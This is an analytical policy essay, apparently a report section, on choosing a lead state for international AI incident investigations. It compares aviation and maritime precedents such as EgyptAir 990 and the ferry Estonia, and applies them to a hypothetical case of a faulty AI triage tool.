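Delegation is a useful test of whether states accept the findings of a lead they have chosen. EgyptAir flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic off Massachusetts on 31 October 1999, killing all 217 people on board. Because the crash was in international waters, Egypt was responsible for the investigation as the State of Registry, but it delegated the investigation to the United States (NTSB 2002).

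The United States led the investigation instead of participating as the state where Boeing designed and built the aircraft. Egypt, which would otherwise have led, appointed an accredited representative from its civil aviation authority, and EgyptAir supplied a technical adviser. According to NTSB's *EgyptAir Flight 990* (2002), Boeing, Pratt & Whitney (the engine maker) and the FAA were also parties to the investigation.

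In March 2002 the NTSB attributed the crash to the relief first officer's control inputs but did not determine why he made them. According to the American broadcaster VOA, Egypt rejected this finding, issued its own report and called for the investigation to be reopened. Learmount wrote in Flight International that the two countries' conclusions were completely at odds.

Egypt could still make its disagreement public. The NTSB's final report included Egypt's response to the draft as an attachment. The Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority's *Report of Investigation of Accident* set out the Egyptian case at length. But Egypt could not take back the lead or make the NTSB change its findings.

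The present edition of Annex 13 would give Egypt little more. Under paragraph 5.13, the state that conducted an investigation must reopen it if new and significant evidence appears. If another state instituted the investigation, the conducting state needs that state's consent first. A state in Egypt's position could therefore have a veto over reopening, but it could not insist on reopening without new evidence.

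Egypt's consent to the lead secured its participation, but Egypt still rejected the result. This weakens the case for an agreed lead but doesn't defeat it, since Egypt might have rejected the same finding from a lead it had not chosen. In its guidance on delegation (Attachment F to the Annex), ICAO recommends defining each party's responsibilities clearly and expects a formal agreement when a state delegates the whole investigation. An AI agreement could also give the delegating state the right to request additional tests before the report is final.

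Keeping the lead can also cause trouble. EgyptAir flight 804, an Airbus flying from Paris to Cairo, crashed in international waters in May 2016 with 66 people on board. Egypt was the state of registry and of the operator, and this time it ran the investigation. The Flight Safety Foundation later reported that France's BEA seemed frustrated by the lack of progress and was ready to resume work if Egypt restarted the investigation. Under the consent principle, France could offer help but could not take over the investigation.

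### When the lead publishes nothing

Any rule that relies on a single lead state fails if that state does not finish the investigation. *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say* (Lampert, Reuters, 12 November 2026) reports that final reports appear for only about half of the air accidents that states investigate under international rules. The figure comes from Mark Searle, head of safety at the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines. He said the share was hovering around 50% with no sign of improvement.

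Airlines have an interest in these reports but little reason to exaggerate how many are missing. The figure is also striking because aviation has had decades to build its investigation authorities, whereas an AI agreement would probably start with many states that had never investigated an AI incident.

Shipping has the same problem despite its more flexible rule, as the flag states' poor reporting record shows. IUMI's *Casualty Investigations* (2026), a policy paper from the association of marine insurers, points out that the code requires states to finish "as quickly as practicable" but sets no deadline. IMO members are reviewing the code, with a target date of 2028, and the insurers want states to give regular updates on unfinished investigations.

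Annex 13 has a partial remedy for when the lead state publishes nothing. If the lead releases neither a final report nor an interim statement within a reasonable time, paragraph 6.6.1 lets another participating state ask it for permission to release a statement on safety issues. If the lead agrees, or does not reply within thirty days, that state should release the statement after coordinating with the other participants. The provision is only a Recommended Practice, and the lead can block the statement by refusing. It also helps only states that already have enough information to say something useful.

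A stronger version for AI investigations could let any participant publish urgent safety findings after a fixed period unless the lead state showed that publication would cause harm. Waiting a year for permission would be dangerous because the update to the triage tool might still be running in other hospitals.

### A joint team

A joint team is meant to prevent one government from leaving an investigation unfinished. Members from Brazil, Portugal, Germany and the United States would each collect evidence under their own country's law and share it with the others. The team could then compare the hospital logs with the German update and the American test results without separate requests between governments. No member could suppress the findings alone, because the others would have the same evidence.

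Estonia, Finland and Sweden shared control of the investigation after the ferry *Estonia* sank in the Baltic Sea on 28 September 1994, killing 852 people. They set up a joint commission under an Estonian chairman. The first chairman resigned in 1996, and the commission published its final report in December 1997, more than three years after the sinking. After a 2020 documentary showed unexplained damage to the hull, the three countries' authorities began a new assessment together. The joint investigation was slow and controversial, but none of the three countries could dismiss its report as another country's work.

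Critics can doubt that a shared team would reach a conclusion even if they accept that it would collect more evidence. If all four governments must approve the report, the team may remove every sentence that any of them dislikes. Having four authorities in charge also makes it harder to determine who is responsible for delays.

A team can avoid the vetoes if it adopts findings by majority vote and prints any dissent in full. It can avoid confusion by choosing one member to set deadlines, call meetings and keep the evidence. That member would in effect be a lead, but with less power than the lead in Annex 13, because it could not limit the others' access or hold back the report. The coordinating authority for medical devices has a similar role.

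### The triage case under each rule

| Rule | Who leads | Who takes part | Who must supply evidence | How a deadlock over the lead ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State most harmed | Brazil | Portugal, Germany, United States | All five states | A count of victims on a fixed date, then lots |
| Developer's home state | United States, or Germany if the firm that sells the tool counts | Brazil, Portugal and whichever of the two does not lead | All five states | A binding vote, if a body like the EU's board exists |
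| Host state | United Arab Emirates | Brazil, Portugal, Germany, United States | All five states | A neutral panel's advice |
| Agreed lead | Possibly Portugal | The other states with victims or important information | All five states | Parallel investigations, unless a default applies |
| Joint team | Brazil, Portugal, Germany and the United States together | The Emirates, on matters to do with hosting | All five states | The team votes on a coordinator |

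The duty to supply evidence is the same under every rule, because the location of the records does not depend on who leads. But the rules differ in whether the lead state can obtain those records under its own law or has to ask another government. Germany could obtain the most important records itself, Brazil could obtain most of the medical records, and the Emirates could obtain only a connection log. These differences would matter less if every state reliably complied with requests.

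### If one state refuses

If the United States refused to take part or to make its developer hand over anything, Brazil could still lead as the most harmed state. The German firm has its own copy of the model, so investigators could compare the versions before and after the update, as they could with an open-weight model. But they might never learn whether a weakness in the original model had contributed, and hospitals using other products built on that model would then get no warning.

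The same refusal would do much more damage under the home-state rule if the United States were the designated lead, because there would be no investigation unless the agreement named a successor. Annex 13 has an order of succession, but an outright refusal within thirty days blocks the next state from taking over. An AI agreement would need to treat a refusal the same way as a failure to reply and move the lead to Germany or Brazil.

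Choosing a lead by agreement would depend on whether the other four states could proceed without American consent. If the agreement required unanimity, the United States could block any choice, and the maritime default would leave Brazil, Portugal and Germany to run separate investigations. If the other states could choose a lead among themselves, they would lose only the American records. A joint team would also lose only those records, and its report could list what it had requested but not received. The Emirates could lead as host state without the United States, but it would still depend on Germany for almost everything useful.

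A refusal by Germany would be worse in this case, even though no German patient was hurt and the original model was American, because Germany is the state that can make the firm produce the update, the request log and the adapted model. Without them, Brazilian investigators could show that the tool had ranked patients wrongly but could not compare versions to find out why. If the American developer had kept the model on its own servers and given the German firm access over the internet, the United States would have much of the power to obstruct instead. A state's ability to obstruct an investigation therefore depends on the evidence within its reach, whatever role the rules give it.

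This favours an agreed lead with a short deadline and the most harmed state as the default. Governments would have, say, fourteen days to choose the best-placed investigator, and every state concerned would have to preserve records in the meantime. If they failed to agree, Brazil would lead as the most harmed state. The main drawback is that a default lead might have few records of its own and little power over foreign companies. But a home state could not stop the investigation by refusing to cooperate, whereas it could if it were the default lead. It would also have a reason to negotiate, because if talks failed, the victims' government would write the report without its help.
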